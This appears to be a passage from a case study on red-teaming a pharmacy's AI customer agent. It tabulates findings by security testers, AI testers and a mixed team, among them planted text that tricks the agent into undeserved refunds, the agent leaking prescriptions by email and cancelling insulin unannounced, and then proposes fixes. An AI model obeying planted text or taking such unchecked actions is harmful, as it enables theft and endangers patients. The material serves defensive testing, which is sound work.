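**The report.** The team presents each finding with its consequences and the number of trials behind it:

| Finding | Security testers alone | AI testers alone | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can change the card on other people's orders | Found, with no way to get money out | Missed | Thieves can collect other people's refunds |
| Planted text wins an undeserved refund | Missed | Found, with money going back to the buyer | The second half of the same theft |
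| The agent can read every prescription | Found, with no known way to exploit it | A single leak, of unknown extent | An outsider can obtain prescriptions by email |
| The agent cancels insulin without telling anyone | Missed | Found only if a tester thinks like a pharmacist | A patient may come to harm |

The theft supports the SEI's second premise, although two separate teams could have discovered it by sharing their findings. The case is also designed so that the flaws combine, which may happen less often in real systems. The first premise does not cover the insulin email, which the team found because the owner had listed harm to patients and hired someone who could recognise it.

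The repairs differ as much as the findings. A programmer can block the theft at once by making the website check who owns an order, and can verify that check with a few tests. The pharmacy can also take away the agent's access to prescriptions. Planted text may still fool the agent, so a person should approve any refund to a card that has changed recently. The suppliers of the website and the agent need private reports. The pharmacy has to fix the insulin problem itself. Its pharmacist has to list the medicines that nobody should stop without a phone call, and an ordinary program that the agent can't overrule should hold those cancellations until someone has made the call.
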